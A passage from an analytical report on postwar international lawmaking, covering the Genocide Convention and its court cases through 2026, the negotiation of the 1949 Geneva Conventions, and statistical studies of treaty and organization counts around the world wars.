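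The United States signed two days after the Assembly's vote and ratified in November 1988, almost forty years later. It attached a reservation that no one can take it to the Court under the convention without its specific consent. Gustavus Adolphus College's *The (Not So) New Order After World War II* compares this delay with the American refusal to join the League of Nations. The case fits Schweller's argument that institutions do little to bind strong states.

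### From Eichmann to Myanmar

The convention created no body to monitor compliance, and for more than forty years there was no international criminal court to try suspects. In 1961, Israel tried Adolf Eichmann, who had organized the deportation of Jews to the death camps. His lawyers argued that Article VI left such trials to the country where the crimes took place. The Israeli courts replied that customary law allowed any state to try him.

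The Security Council set up tribunals for the former Yugoslavia in 1993 and Rwanda in 1994, after mass killings in both places had begun. In 1998 the Rwanda tribunal convicted a local mayor, Jean-Paul Akayesu, of genocide, in the first judgment for that crime by an international court.

Cases against states took even longer. In 2007 the International Court of Justice ruled that Serbia had failed to prevent the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 Muslim men and boys. It did not find that Serbia had committed genocide. The Court also decided that a state must use whatever influence it has to restrain those likely to commit genocide, even outside its borders. This made the duty to prevent genocide more specific than the 1948 text had.

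On 19 November 2026, almost seventy-eight years after the convention's adoption, the Court for the first time held a state responsible for committing genocide. The Gambia had sued Myanmar in 2019 over its army's 2017 attacks on the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. By nine votes to six, the judges found that Myanmar had intended to destroy the Rohingya in northern Rakhine State, according to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026). They accepted evidence that Myanmar's forces had killed about 10,000 people. More than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh.

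Intent was the hardest question, and takes up 96 of the 646 paragraphs in the International Court of Justice's *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2026). The Court asked whether the only reasonable inference from what the army did was that it intended to destroy the Rohingya as a group. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026), the six dissenting judges had no doubt that the army had committed serious abuses, but thought that it might have meant to expel the Rohingya or punish them collectively. Their argument depends on the distinction between destroying a group and driving it out, which delegates kept in 1948.

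The Court ordered Myanmar to investigate and punish those responsible, let refugees return safely, and pay compensation. Later proceedings will set the amount. The Court cannot directly enforce its order (Bragg, 2026, *Myanmar becomes first state found responsible for genocide by UN court*). If Myanmar does not comply, the matter can go to the Security Council, where any permanent member could veto a response. Myanmar's government called the ruling a "great disappointment" (AFP, 2026, *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair*).

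Other cases are moving slowly. In December 2023 South Africa accused Israel of committing genocide in Gaza, which Israel denies. Israel's next written argument is not due until May 2029, according to allAfrica's *Israel Has Until 2029 to Answer South Africa's Genocide Case* (2026). Nicaragua is suing Germany for "facilitating genocide" by supporting Israel. In September 2026 Germany asked the judges to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction, according to AFP's *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026). Ukraine is suing Russia, which it accuses of inventing a genocide to justify its 2022 invasion.

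### How much the Holocaust influenced the vote

The Holocaust clearly helped put genocide on the UN's agenda. Dihigo's speech was about Nazi crimes that had gone unpunished, and the Nuremberg judgment had described the extermination of the Jews only weeks earlier. It is less clear that knowledge of the Holocaust decided how governments voted. Britain had helped run the trial but still opposed a separate convention. The seven-state committee's draft mentioned the Nuremberg judgment in its preamble, but the final text refers instead to losses from genocide "at all periods of history."

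Delegates also had other victims in mind. Pakistan's amendment on forced conversions and places of worship came a year after the partition of India, when Hindus, Muslims and Sikhs killed one another in huge numbers. Much of the rest of the debate was about what governments might have to stop doing to their own minorities and opponents. A delegate could be horrified by Auschwitz and still not want foreigners to question how his own government treated these groups.

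Comparing 1933 with 1948 gives a rough idea of the war's influence. Lemkin and Pella were involved both times, with the same basic proposal, but in 1933 it made no progress. By 1948 the Nazis had shown what extermination meant, and governments had created the General Assembly, where three smaller states could force a discussion. Both changes came out of the war, so without it there would probably have been no convention as early as 1948. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference was due to horror and how much to the new forum. Kingdon's concept of policy windows fits this case well, since the proposal existed long before political conditions allowed its adoption.

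### Whether the victors led

Lemkin and the smaller states started the convention and kept it from being abandoned. Cuba, India and Panama had all been on the Allied side, but they were not the main designers of the postwar order. The great powers disagreed among themselves. The United Nations' *Hundred and Second Meeting* (1948) opens with a roll call on deleting an article about appeals to UN bodies. The United States and Britain voted for the deletion, while the Soviet Union, France and China voted against it. The deletion passed by three votes, although the final text included a similar article.

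The great powers had much more influence over what the convention left out. Political groups were dropped because the United States thought the treaty would fail if it covered them, and the Soviet Union's objections helped to keep the provision for an international court weak. Each side in the early Cold War had also backed a clause that could have embarrassed the other. A ban on destroying political groups might have covered Stalin's purges, and a ban on cultural genocide might have covered colonial powers' treatment of their subjects. Lascurettes would expect rivals to aim rules at each other like this, but both sides could vote in the assembly, and neither clause survived.

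The convention fits Ikenberry's bargain poorly, because weaker states proposed the limits, and the leading state helped narrow them and then stayed out until 1988. Britain did not join until 1970. The convention gained members without either, which is good evidence that a sweeping treaty does not need the leading victors as parties. It is weaker evidence that such a treaty can work without them, because no international court convicted anyone under the convention's definition until the 1990s, and the Security Council had to create the court that did.

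## How the 1949 Geneva Conventions were negotiated

### The law as it stood in 1939

The Geneva Conventions trace back to the Battle of Solferino in northern Italy in 1859, where Henri Dunant, a businessman from Geneva, came upon tens of thousands of casualties, many of them lying unattended. His campaign led to the founding of the ICRC in 1863 and, a year later, to a convention of ten articles that protected wounded soldiers and the people treating them. Governments extended the convention to war at sea in 1899 and revised it in 1906. In 1929, after the existing rules had done little for prisoners of war in the First World War, they revised it again and added a separate convention on prisoners.

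The Soviet Union never joined the 1929 prisoner convention, and Germany used this as an excuse for its treatment of Soviet prisoners, of whom about three million died. Japan signed the convention but did not ratify it. The convention worked better between states that had both joined. The ICRC credited it with protecting the lives of millions of prisoners, though the ICRC had drafted the convention and so was not a neutral judge.

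Civilians had much less protection. The Hague Regulations of 1907 included fifteen articles on occupied territory, which banned pillage and collective punishment. They did not mention hostages or deportation, and they did not protect civilians whom a government interned on its own soil for holding enemy passports. The ICRC's *Projet de convention concernant la condition et la protection des civils* (1934) stated, with only slight exaggeration, that the First World War had turned the civilian into an enemy and that no treaty protected civilians.

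The document introduced a draft convention that a Red Cross conference in Tokyo adopted that October. The Tokyo draft built on the Hague articles and covered enemy civilians in a belligerent's own territory and in territory it occupied. It banned most deportations from occupied territory. It allowed an occupier to take hostages in exceptional cases, but not to kill them.

### What the cancelled 1940 conference shows

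A Red Cross conference cannot make a treaty, so the Tokyo draft needed a diplomatic conference of governments. Governments were in no hurry, and Switzerland could not announce a conference until June 1939. It was planned for early 1940, but the outbreak of war prevented it. According to the legal database Lagen.nu, the ICRC asked the belligerents in the first days of the war to apply the draft anyway. They agreed only to treat interned enemy civilians much like prisoners of war, which did not protect the people of occupied Europe.

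The Second World War delayed the civilian convention in the sense that it stopped a scheduled meeting, but that meeting might not have succeeded. In *Preparing for War*, the historian Boyd van Dijk (2022) blames opposition from the great powers for the ICRC's long wait between the wars. Even after the war, in 1949, Britain and the United States still had serious doubts about a civilian convention. *Interwar interactions in the development of the protection of civilians* criticizes lawyers' use of history as "often limited and self-serving," which is a useful warning against presenting the Tokyo draft as an early version of a treaty that was bound to come.

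If the conference planned for 1940 had succeeded, it would probably have produced a weaker treaty than the 1949 Conventions. The 1949 text bans hostage-taking outright, clearly because of what happened during the Second World War. The Tokyo draft, which the 1940 conference was due to consider, also had no rules for civil wars.

Van Dijk traces several of the main ideas of 1949, including a separate convention for civilians, to the First World War and the 1920s. Governments were already considering how to protect civilians before the Second World War began, and they had a draft and a date for the conference. Someone who believes that sweeping treaties need a world war can still cite the First World War.

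### The Red Cross as drafter

When the ICRC began drafting new conventions in 1945, critics were attacking it for having done too little for Soviet prisoners and Jewish civilians. The Soviet Union was especially hostile, and several governments considered taking the project away from the Swiss.

Jean Pictet, an ICRC lawyer, led a small drafting team. He followed the UN's work on human rights closely, and his draft on civilians banned collective penalties and required humane treatment "in all circumstances." He was also careful about what governments would accept, and later said that nothing was "more dangerous than 'unbridled humanitarianism.'"

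This caution left out people persecuted by their own government, such as German Jews, although Holocaust survivors wanted the convention to cover them. According to van Dijk (2022), some of the ICRC's experts were in favor, but others feared that the great powers would object. Max Huber, a former ICRC president, explained publicly that the organization could act successfully only where states would grant each other the same treatment, and states could not make such an exchange over their own citizens. The ICRC dropped the proposal and resisted attempts to restore it.

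In April 1947 government experts met in Geneva to discuss the drafts. The ICRC had at first invited only the Allied states that signed the wartime Declaration by United Nations. The Soviet Union attended neither this meeting nor the Red Cross conference in Stockholm in August 1948, which amended and approved the drafts. Van Dijk's article *The Great Humanitarian* (2019) dates Moscow's announcement that it would attend the diplomatic conference to the night of 15 April 1949, six days before the conference opened.

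### The four conventions

The conference met in Geneva from 21 April to 12 August 1949, with 64 states involved. It could have written one convention for all victims of war, but it kept four:

| Convention | Whom it protects | What it replaced or added to |
|---|---|---|
| First | Wounded and sick soldiers on land, and medical staff | The convention of 1864, as revised in 1906 and 1929 |
| Second | Wounded, sick and shipwrecked members of armed forces at sea, and hospital ships | A Hague convention of 1907 |
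| Third | Prisoners of war | The prisoner convention of 1929 |
| Fourth | Civilians in the hands of an enemy or occupying power | Nothing of the kind, apart from the Hague articles on occupation |

Negotiators disagreed relatively little about the first two Conventions. Most of their disputes were over the Fourth Convention, the Third Convention's definition of a prisoner of war, and a few articles common to all four.

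### Occupiers and the occupied

Under the Fourth Convention, an occupying power may not take hostages, torture people for information, punish one person for what another did, deport people from occupied territory, or move its own civilians into it. It must make sure, as far as it can, that the population has food and medicine, and it must let relief in if supplies run short. Local criminal law mostly stays in force.

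Governments that had recently lived under occupation pressed hardest for these rules. Just Security's *Review of Preparing for War* lists the Soviet Union, France, China and the Netherlands among them. Several of their delegates had fought in the resistance, and some had been interrogated by the Gestapo. Britain and the United States, which were occupying Germany and expected to be occupiers again, accused these governments of seeing war through "the eyes of defeat."

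The two sides clashed over when an occupier could execute civilians. Article 68 allows it only for espionage, serious sabotage or intentional killing, and only if local law allowed the death penalty for that crime before the occupation. A government that feared invasion could therefore protect its people by abolishing the death penalty beforehand. Britain and the United States disliked this so much that both considered not signing the Fourth Convention, but they eventually signed with reservations on this point.

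The other big dispute was over resistance fighters. If captured partisans count as prisoners of war, the occupier may not punish them merely for fighting. If they don't, it can try them as criminals, and armies had traditionally shot them. As a compromise, the Third Convention gives prisoner-of-war status to members of resistance movements in occupied territory if they have a responsible commander, wear a fixed sign recognizable at a distance, carry their weapons openly and obey the laws of war. Few members of the French underground could have met these conditions and survived for long.

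France had itself been occupied during the war, and it came to Geneva arguing for stronger protection of people under occupation. But it was also fighting an insurgency in Indochina and expected to face others. During the conference it moved toward the British view of irregular fighters. It also accepted a clause, now Article 5 of the Fourth Convention, that lets a government withhold many of the convention's protections from civilians it suspects of threatening its security.

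### Civil wars and common Article 3

Article 3 is identical in all four conventions, so lawyers call it "common" Article 3. It applies to an "armed conflict not of an international character" and binds each side, including rebels who did not sign the conventions. Each side must treat people taking no active part in the fighting humanely, including wounded or surrendered soldiers. The article bans killing, torturing or humiliating them, taking them hostage, and sentencing or executing them without a proper trial.

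The article does not make captured rebels prisoners of war, so a government may still put them on trial for rebellion. It also states that applying it does not change the parties' legal status, to reassure governments that they would not be recognizing the rebels. The Stockholm drafts would have applied the conventions as a whole to civil wars, with some conditions.

Even the short version of common Article 3 shocked some lawyers. Kathryn Greenman collects early reactions that range from "revolutionary" to "legal heresy." Van Dijk calls it the first binding rule to challenge states' absolute sovereignty at home and in their colonies for humanitarian reasons. The same could fairly be said of the Genocide Convention, which the General Assembly had adopted eight months earlier, although common Article 3 entered into force first.

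In a summary of his book *Lawmaking under Pressure*, the political scientist Giovanni Mantilla (2020) explains how states adopted a rule on civil wars despite opposition led by two empires, Britain and France. A loose coalition of small European and Latin American states arrived in Geneva ready to regulate such wars, with the Spanish Civil War in mind. Britain and France warned that the rule would encourage rebellion and protect rebels, but failed to frighten the other delegations. The Soviet bloc backed the rule and publicly scorned Britain and France for resisting it. The British and French governments saw the hypocrisy, since the Soviet Union was then putting down insurgencies in Eastern Europe, but they were still embarrassed because the press was watching.

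London and Paris then gave their delegations more room to negotiate, and the two countries went from blocking the rule to leading the drafting. They helped write an article that humanitarians could welcome, but left "armed conflict" undefined, with no threshold to separate it from a "disturbance". Mantilla's *Forum Isolation* argues that the ambiguity was deliberate. Governments later used the ambiguity to deny that the article applied in Kenya, Aden and Algeria.

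The voting record gives Mantilla's argument some indirect support. Burma, which had recently become independent and was fighting several rebellions, wanted to delete the article and proposed a secret ballot. Britain and the United States supported this, and the Soviet delegates objected. These positions make sense if publicity was deterring opponents from voting against the article. According to *The Great Humanitarian*, the Dutch and the Canadians voted for deletion, and Australia, Belgium and Portugal probably did too. The exact count is unclear, and nobody knows for certain how Britain and France voted in the secret ballot.

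Burma's motion also shows that states did not simply divide into empires and everyone else. Several newly independent states were wary of the article because they had rebels of their own. The Dutch had conflicting interests, since they wanted protection for resistance fighters after five years under German occupation but were also at war with Indonesian nationalists.

### Bombing, blockade and the atomic bomb

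Bombing and hunger had killed huge numbers of civilians in the war, and the 1949 conventions do very little about either. Pictet wanted rules against indiscriminate bombing, partly because the Nuremberg judges had said nothing about it. Huber and other senior colleagues thought this would provoke Britain and the United States, which had opposed similar ideas before. The two governments applied heavy pressure, and the ICRC postponed the issue until after the conference. The Swiss government feared they would walk out, so it also assured them that it would not raise matters they considered "political."

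The British were frank about their reasons in private. Although London had been through the Blitz, the Foreign Office wrote in a memo that all the great powers intended to bomb cities "if it suits them" (quoted in Just Security from van Dijk's book).

The Soviet Union raised the subject of bombing in Geneva, hoping to restrict American air power and score propaganda points. Western delegates replied that the Red Cross dealt with victims and that weapons belonged to the Hague treaties or the UN, where talks on controlling atomic energy were already deadlocked. Lawyers still distinguish "Geneva law", which protects victims, from "Hague law", which covers weapons. Van Dijk argues that this distinction was not settled in 1949, and that Western delegations used it mainly to keep bombing out of the negotiations. The conventions themselves blur it, since they protect the wounded by forbidding attacks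 on hospitals.

The Conventions treated starvation similarly. Under Article 23 of the Fourth Convention, a blockading state must let through medical supplies for civilians, and essential food for children under fifteen, pregnant women and new mothers. It can refuse even these if it has serious reasons to think the enemy would divert them or gain a definite advantage. It could lawfully keep food from everyone else. States did not ban indiscriminate attacks or starvation as a method of warfare until 1977, when they adopted an additional treaty, Protocol I, which the United States has not ratified.

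### Grave breaches and inspection

Each convention lists "grave breaches," which in the Fourth include wilful killing, torture, unlawful deportation and taking hostages. A party must search for people suspected of these crimes, whatever their nationality, and either try them or hand them over to another party that will. Lemkin had asked for this kind of jurisdiction in 1933. Only a few months before the 1949 conventions, governments had refused to put it in the Genocide Convention.

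Governments accepted a duty to prosecute serious violations of the Conventions, but they worded it carefully. Several did not want the Nuremberg term "war crimes" in the text, and four lawyers convened by the ICRC proposed "grave breaches" instead. The list of grave breaches does not name rape. It covers the destruction of property only when this is extensive and "not justified by military necessity," so much of the destruction caused by bombing may not count. The drafters also limited grave breaches to wars between states, so a torturer in a civil war violated common Article 3 without committing a grave breach.

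Almost all the great powers refused to create an international inspectorate or a permanent court. The conference relied instead on "protecting powers," neutral states that look after one belligerent's interests in the other's territory. Wylie and Crossland note in their study of prisoners in the Korean War that all the major belligerents already relied on such states by the First World War. The ICRC can also visit prisoners of war and interned civilians. Just Security's reviewer thinks governments preferred the ICRC as an inspector because they could refuse or manipulate it more easily than a UN body. The Soviet Union, otherwise the ICRC's most useful ally at Geneva, opposed stronger inspection because it did not want anyone visiting the Gulag.

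### Why the text came out as it did

Van Dijk mainly argues that the delegates were preparing for the next war as much as reacting to the last one. This explains several things that horror at the Second World War cannot, such as Britain's defense of bombing and the Dutch vote on civil wars. But the two motives are sometimes impossible to separate. A French delegate who remembered the Gestapo and feared a Soviet invasion had two reasons to want strict limits on an occupier. Van Dijk also had many more British documents than French ones, because the British government gave its delegates detailed instructions and demanded regular reports. His account of Soviet motives rests mainly on non-Soviet sources.

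The experience of war influenced the conventions most where governments could imagine their own people as victims again, which is probably why the rules on hostages and deportation are strong. It had much less influence on how the conventions dealt with bombing, most of which the strongest air powers expected to do themselves, and with the persecution of a state's own citizens, where no government stood to gain protection for its people.

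The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) mattered because it had a draft text. In 1949 the UN's International Law Commission declined to take up the laws of war, partly because doing so might suggest a lack of confidence in the UN's ability to keep the peace. Without the ICRC, there might have been no draft to discuss while governments were still willing to meet, which is close to what Kingdon's idea of a policy window would predict. The ICRC's neutrality made it acceptable as a host and drafter, but also made it timid. It had no vote at the conference, and it kept its place by dropping proposals before the great powers could reject them.

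Britain and the United States spent most of the conference trying to weaken the text, rather than leading in the way Ikenberry's theory requires of victors. Their strongest leverage was the threat to leave. The threat worked well on bombing, where everyone knew they meant it, and less well on occupation and civil wars. Schweller's prediction that strong states will remove whatever would restrict them is therefore about half right here.

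Most surprisingly, the early Cold War seems to have helped the negotiations. The conference opened less than three weeks after twelve Western states signed the NATO treaty, while the Soviet Union was still blockading Berlin. The wartime alliance that wrote the UN Charter was gone, so the conference was not victor-led in the sense of a group of winners agreeing on rules for everyone else. Rivalry slowed the talks and nearly ended them more than once, but it also gave the Soviet Union a reason to support rules that would embarrass its opponents, who in turn had a reason to avoid looking worse than the Soviets. The two blocs also sometimes voted for each other's proposals.

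### Ratification and compliance

The conventions needed only two ratifications to enter into force, compared with twenty for the Genocide Convention. Switzerland and Yugoslavia supplied them in the spring of 1950, and the conventions took effect six months later, on 21 October. The larger powers took longer:

| State | Date of joining |
|---|---|
| France | 28 June 1951 |
| Japan | 21 April 1953 |
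| Soviet Union | 10 May 1954 |
| West Germany | 3 September 1954 |
| United States | 2 August 1955 |
| China | 28 December 1956 |
| Britain | 23 September 1957 |

Japan and West Germany, the defeated powers, were bound before the United States and Britain. Today the conventions have 196 parties.

The Korean War began before the conventions were in force and ended before the United States or China had ratified them. North Korea promised to respect the rules on prisoners but did not let the ICRC visit its camps. North Vietnam had joined the conventions but called captured American pilots war criminals and denied them prisoner-of-war status. After the September 11 attacks, the Bush administration decided that not even common Article 3 protected members of al-Qaeda. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that it did, so in this case the article's vague wording worked against a government.

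The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Preparing for War* argues that humanitarian law only appeared to be absent from the recent wars in Yemen, Syria and Ukraine. This is partly true of Ukraine, where each side holds the other's soldiers and so has a reason to exchange them. In May 2025, Russia and Ukraine exchanged 1,000 prisoners each over three days. But reciprocity doesn't always make captivity humane. That March, a UN inquiry had concluded that Russian authorities were torturing detainees and making people disappear on a scale that amounted to crimes against humanity.

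Civilians under occupation have less to bargain with. In March 2025, Switzerland invited all the parties to the Fourth Convention to a conference on the Convention and the Palestinian territories, then cancelled it a day before it was due to open because the parties could not agree on a text. That October, the International Court of Justice advised that Israel was obliged to let UN relief into Gaza, to allow the ICRC to visit Palestinian detainees, and not to use starvation as a method of warfare. Israel rejected the opinion, which is not binding.

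The Geneva Conventions remain hardest to enforce in civil wars. The Gambia sued Myanmar at the International Court of Justice under the Genocide Convention. Killing thousands of villagers in an internal armed conflict would also violate common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions, but they have no clause that lets one party take another to the Court.

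## Counts of treaties and organizations before and after great wars

To judge whether the years after a world war were unusual, we need to know how many agreements governments made in other years. Negotiating records only show how governments made a particular treaty. Researchers have mostly counted intergovernmental organizations and multilateral treaties (those among three or more states). The world wars clearly affected the number of organizations, but the evidence from treaties is more mixed.

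### How researchers count organizations

Much of this research builds on a list that Michael Wallace and J. David Singer compiled for the Correlates of War Project, which collects historical data on war. The original list covered 237 organizations and 148 states between 1815 and 1964, according to ICPSR's *Correlates of War Project Series*, an archive's guide to the data. The project's *Intergovernmental Organizations (v3)* extends the list to 2014. Up to 1965 it records members only once every five years, which makes a burst of lawmaking harder to date. For example, organizations founded in 1946 and 1949 both first appear in 1950.

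*What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2021) uses an expanded dataset of 561 organizations founded since 1815. An organization counts as dead if its founding treaty expires, its members dissolve it, another organization absorbs or replaces it, or it does nothing for ten years. The article counts 216 deaths, about two-fifths of the total, while a 2018 version of the data has 218.

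The list leaves out bodies that existing organizations created, such as UNICEF, which the UN General Assembly set up in 1946. These bodies now outnumber the organizations that states founded directly, so the list understates how many institutions came out of the UN Charter.

### World wars destroy organizations too

Theories of victor-led order usually treat a great war as the beginning of a new order. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni points out that scholars have written far more about the bargains struck at Versailles and Bretton Woods than about the arrangements those bargains displaced.

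In the 2018 version of the data, 19 percent of existing organizations died in the 1910s, 25 percent in the 1930s and 29 percent in the 1940s, compared with 5 percent in the 1980s. Among European organizations, 60 percent died in the 1910s and 78 percent in the 1930s.

Security, trade and political organizations died at higher rates than technical ones, such as those that set postal or scientific standards. Between 1914 and 1923, 46 percent of non-technical organizations died, compared with 11 percent of technical ones. Between 1939 and 1949, the figures were 38 and 16 percent. New organizations were especially vulnerable in the second period, when 55 percent of those less than ten years old died. Technical organizations died at their highest rate, 29 percent, during the Great Depression rather than in either war period.

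Some of the damage to international organizations came before the Second World War began. In November 1936 Germany withdrew from the international commissions that managed the Danube, Elbe, Oder and Rhine rivers. Three of them never met again, but the Rhine commission survives and is the oldest international organization still operating.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni statistically compared how long different kinds of organizations survive. Security bodies were more than twice as likely to die as technical ones, and organizations with more members lasted longer. That doesn't prove that having more members helps an organization survive, because states also tend to join the ones that already work well.

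"Death" can also be misleading, because nearly half of the 218 dead organizations passed some of their work to another body. Sixty-one had a successor, and another 40 merged with or joined another organization. When the UN replaced the League of Nations, for example, that counts as one death and one founding. Technical bodies often passed on their work this way, while security bodies more often ended without a replacement.

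Governments founded fewer organizations around the time of each world war and many more just afterward. This supports the timing part of the general claim, but some of the new organizations replaced ones that the war had destroyed, so a count of foundings alone would overstate the growth that followed each war.

Governments also founded organizations without a great war, creating 48 between 1815 and 1914, about half of them after 1900. Of the 47 that existed in 1914, 31 survived the First World War and its aftermath, and 14 were still operating a century later. The survivors include today's International Telecommunication Union and Universal Postal Union. These organizations are useful, but governments did not have to give up anything vital to their security to create them.

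### Foundings and the end of wars

Singer and Wallace (1970), in *Intergovernmental Organization and the Preservation of Peace, 1816–1964*, used the original list to study how organizations relate to war. They measured only wars between states, leaving out civil, colonial and imperial wars. The list includes few alliances because none before NATO and the Warsaw Pact had the permanent secretariat and regular meetings needed to qualify.

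According to Singer's summary of the study in *Vers une science de la politique internationale* (1984), governments founded most of the organizations after a war had ended, and the number in existence had no evident relationship to the amount of war between states over the next five years. The study therefore offers some evidence that wars lead to organizations, but none that having more organizations prevents wars.

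Even the support for the first idea is fairly weak. Small and medium-sized wars were common throughout the period, so a new organization would often have followed one of them by chance. The summary also does not separate the two world wars from the rest, although the general claim depends on those two being different.

Samuel Bleicher criticized the study in the same journal in *Intergovernmental Organization and the Preservation of Peace: A Comment on the Abuse of Methodology* (1971). He welcomed the move toward systematic data and found it reasonable to study only wars between states. He also quoted Singer and Wallace's own warning that, with only two sets of variables, "any correlation" might be spurious because something else was affecting both. A reply, *The Use and Abuse of Imagination* (1971), compared such critics to recent converts who are stricter than anyone else in the faith,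 and argued that the rules of scientific inference are guidelines to use with care, not dogmas.

A rough correlation is a reasonable place to start, but a third factor could explain part of it. After 1945 the number of independent states grew quickly, which would have produced more organizations, especially regional ones, even if nobody had learned anything from the war. The war also hastened the end of the European empires, which created many of those states, so the two causes are hard to separate.

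Choosing which years to compare is another problem. Singer reports Kjell Skjelsbaek's finding that future enemies tended to reduce their membership of international organizations in the five years before they fought, as Germany did with the river commissions. Comparing the five years before a war with the five years after it will exaggerate the war's effect, because cooperation was already unusually weak before the war.

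### The long rise in treaty-making

In 2008, Robert Denemark and Matthew Hoffmann instead attributed about 150 years of exponential growth in multilateral treaties to governments increasingly seeing such treaties as the normal way to handle shared problems. On this view, governments would have made more treaties in 1950 than in 1930 even without a war in between.

*The Map of Multilateral Treaty-Making 1600-2000* (Hoffmann, Yonten and colleagues, 2011) studies where governments signed treaties over four centuries. It describes treaty-making as "more of a secular trend than a cyclical pulse," meaning that long-term growth stands out more than repeated surges. Economic cycles had no significant effect on treaty-making, and the rise and decline of dominant states had an inconsistent effect, which fits poorly with any theory that every new leading power produces a wave of treaties. But a weak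 pattern over four centuries does not rule out two exceptional bursts of treaty-making in the twentieth century.

A researcher looking for such a burst has to compare the postwar years with the trend as well as with the years before the war. Suppose, to use an invented rate, that the number of new treaties doubles every 25 years. The 1950s would then have about 1.7 times as many as the 1930s even without a war. Only an increase beyond that would suggest that the war made a difference.

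A French series covering the Second World War shows a much larger increase. *When Structures Become Shackles* (Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters, 2014) reports that the French government's database contains 65 multilateral treaties from the 1930s, 135 from the 1940s and 265 from the 1950s, excluding European ones. The number per decade roughly quadrupled in twenty years and then stopped growing, with 206 in the 1990s. This looks more like a postwar surge than a steady trend. However, the series covers only one country and includes protocols and amendments to older treaties, and the 1930s were an unusually bad time for cooperation.

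The number of organizations fits a trend better. By one count there were 37 in 1909, 132 in 1956 and 293 in 1990. The number grew by about 2.7 percent a year in the first period, which included both world wars, and 2.4 percent a year in the second. At the slower rate, there would have been about 111 organizations in 1956 instead of 132. On these figures, the wars caused heavy losses followed by rapid rebuilding, but left the total only moderately higher than steady growth would have. However, growth after 1956 may also have depended on the order the victors had built, in which case 2.4 percent is not a fair estimate of growth without the wars.

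### Fewer new treaties since 2000

Pauwelyn and colleagues also counted the multilateral treaties that governments deposit with the UN Secretary-General, whose office keeps the official text and records which states join. Their main count includes only new treaties. A broader one includes protocols, amendments and annexes to older treaties:

| Decade | New treaties | All entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 36 | Not reported |
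| 1960s | 35 | 57 |
| 1970s | 36 | 102 |
| 1980s | 34 | 99 |
| 1990s | 37 | 109 |
| 2000s | 20 | 77 |

The lowest ten-year total of new treaties before 2000 was therefore 34, in the 1980s. Reading this figure as an annual minimum would make lawmaking look ten times as fast as it was.

The decline sped up after 2005. Pauwelyn and colleagues found only nine new treaties between 2005 and 2010, and none from 2011 to 2013. Their count for 2013 needs correcting because governments adopted the Arms Trade Treaty that April and the Minamata Convention on mercury that October, and the UN Secretary-General is the depositary for both.

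From 2013 through 2024, governments adopted at least eight new UN-deposited treaties open to all states. They cover arms sales, mercury, investment arbitration, nuclear weapons, commercial mediation, court-ordered sales of ships, wildlife on the high seas and cybercrime. The high-seas treaty entered into force in January 2026. The comparison with the older totals is rough because those also include regional treaties, but eight in twelve years is far fewer than 35 in ten.

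Other databases also show a fall between the 1990s and the 2000s. Multilateral entries in the UN's wider treaty series fell from 406 to 262, and treaties sent to the U.S. Senate fell from 210 to 136. The French total fell by more than half, from 206 to 90, but the Dutch total fell only slightly, from 619 to 587.

Pauwelyn and colleagues attribute the decline partly to the number of treaties already in place and partly to a growing preference for informal arrangements, such as the G20 group of large economies. They do not think governments stopped cooperating. The World Health Organization adopted its first treaty, on tobacco, in 2003, but then dealt with diet and alcohol through non-binding strategies. If Pauwelyn and colleagues are right, part of the decline reflects earlier success, because a field that already has a treaty may not need another.

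*An analysis of stagnation in multilateral law-making* (Kravik 2021) puts more of the blame on the great powers. Kravik, a lawyer at Norway's foreign ministry, agrees that existing treaties have reduced the need for new ones in some fields, but finds that governments still regularly try to negotiate them. He thinks the main obstacle is that the traditional great powers can no longer agree on new binding rules, because the United States and its allies have lost influence relative to others. He expects few new treaties with real regulatory effect until great-power rivalry ends or settles into a new form of cooperation.

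The Cold War totals are a problem for this explanation. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals for four decades, yet governments concluded almost as many new treaties in each of those decades as in the 1990s. Kravik could answer that the two countries had learned to negotiate despite their rivalry. That is plausible for the 1970s, but less so for the 1950s, when the total was just as high. Rivalry may explain why talks on particular subjects fail without explaining why the total fell when it did.

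The law of the sea is Kravik's main exception. Governments have continued to make new treaties on fishing, ship safety and related subjects, partly because nearly all states accept the basic rules. Those rules also distribute rights and duties fairly evenly, so smaller states can combine their bargaining power and make progress even when a great power objects. Negotiators have also avoided permanent forums in which every decision requires consensus. If Kravik is right, smaller states can sometimes keep making law without a dominant power to lead them.

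The 1990s also test Ikenberry's theory, because the end of the Cold War had given the United States a windfall of power. Some lawyers remember the decade as a great period for international law. Pauwelyn and colleagues compare its enthusiasm to that of the years after the First World War and cite an estimate that the number of environmental agreements in force grew by 146 percent. But new UN-deposited treaties rose only from 34 to 37, and 18 percent of existing intergovernmental organizations ceased to exist in the same decade. If a shift in power were enough to produce a burst of lawmaking, one might expect a larger and more general increase.

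### Number and importance

All these totals count a treaty on coffee the same as one that restricts war. Governments have renegotiated the International Coffee Agreement several times since 1962, and the versions up to 2001 appear separately on the UN's list. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 are four treaties, and the UN Charter is one.

The rules for which treaties to count can matter even more. The UN-deposited totals by decade include none of the treaties usually cited for the claim that sweeping treaties need a world war. The series begins in 1950, after the UN Charter, the Genocide Convention, the Geneva Protocol and the Geneva Conventions. Governments also deposited the last two with France and Switzerland, respectively, rather than the UN. The series omits the Montreal Protocol, a leading peacetime counterexample, because it is a protocol to an earlier treaty. The totals are useful evidence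 about the general pace of lawmaking, but they cannot be used to test the claim about sweeping treaties.

This may explain how the different findings can all be right. Most treaties deal with routine matters such as trade, transport and technical standards, and their number can grow steadily as treaty-making spreads. Sweeping treaties are so few that they hardly affect the total. Between the 1950s and the 1990s, the number of new UN-deposited treaties ranged from 34 to 37 a decade, so three extra sweeping treaties in one decade would have been indistinguishable from ordinary variation. World wars could therefore be very important for sweeping treaties while having only an inconsistent effect on the total number of treaties.

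That is a reasonable guess, but none of these studies tests it. To test it, a researcher would have to apply a fixed definition of "sweeping" to every treaty of the past two centuries. Choosing treaties from memory would bias the result, because those that followed a famous war are easier to remember than those from a quiet decade. Even with a complete list, there would be only two world wars to compare.

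## The failed attempt to control atomic energy after 1945

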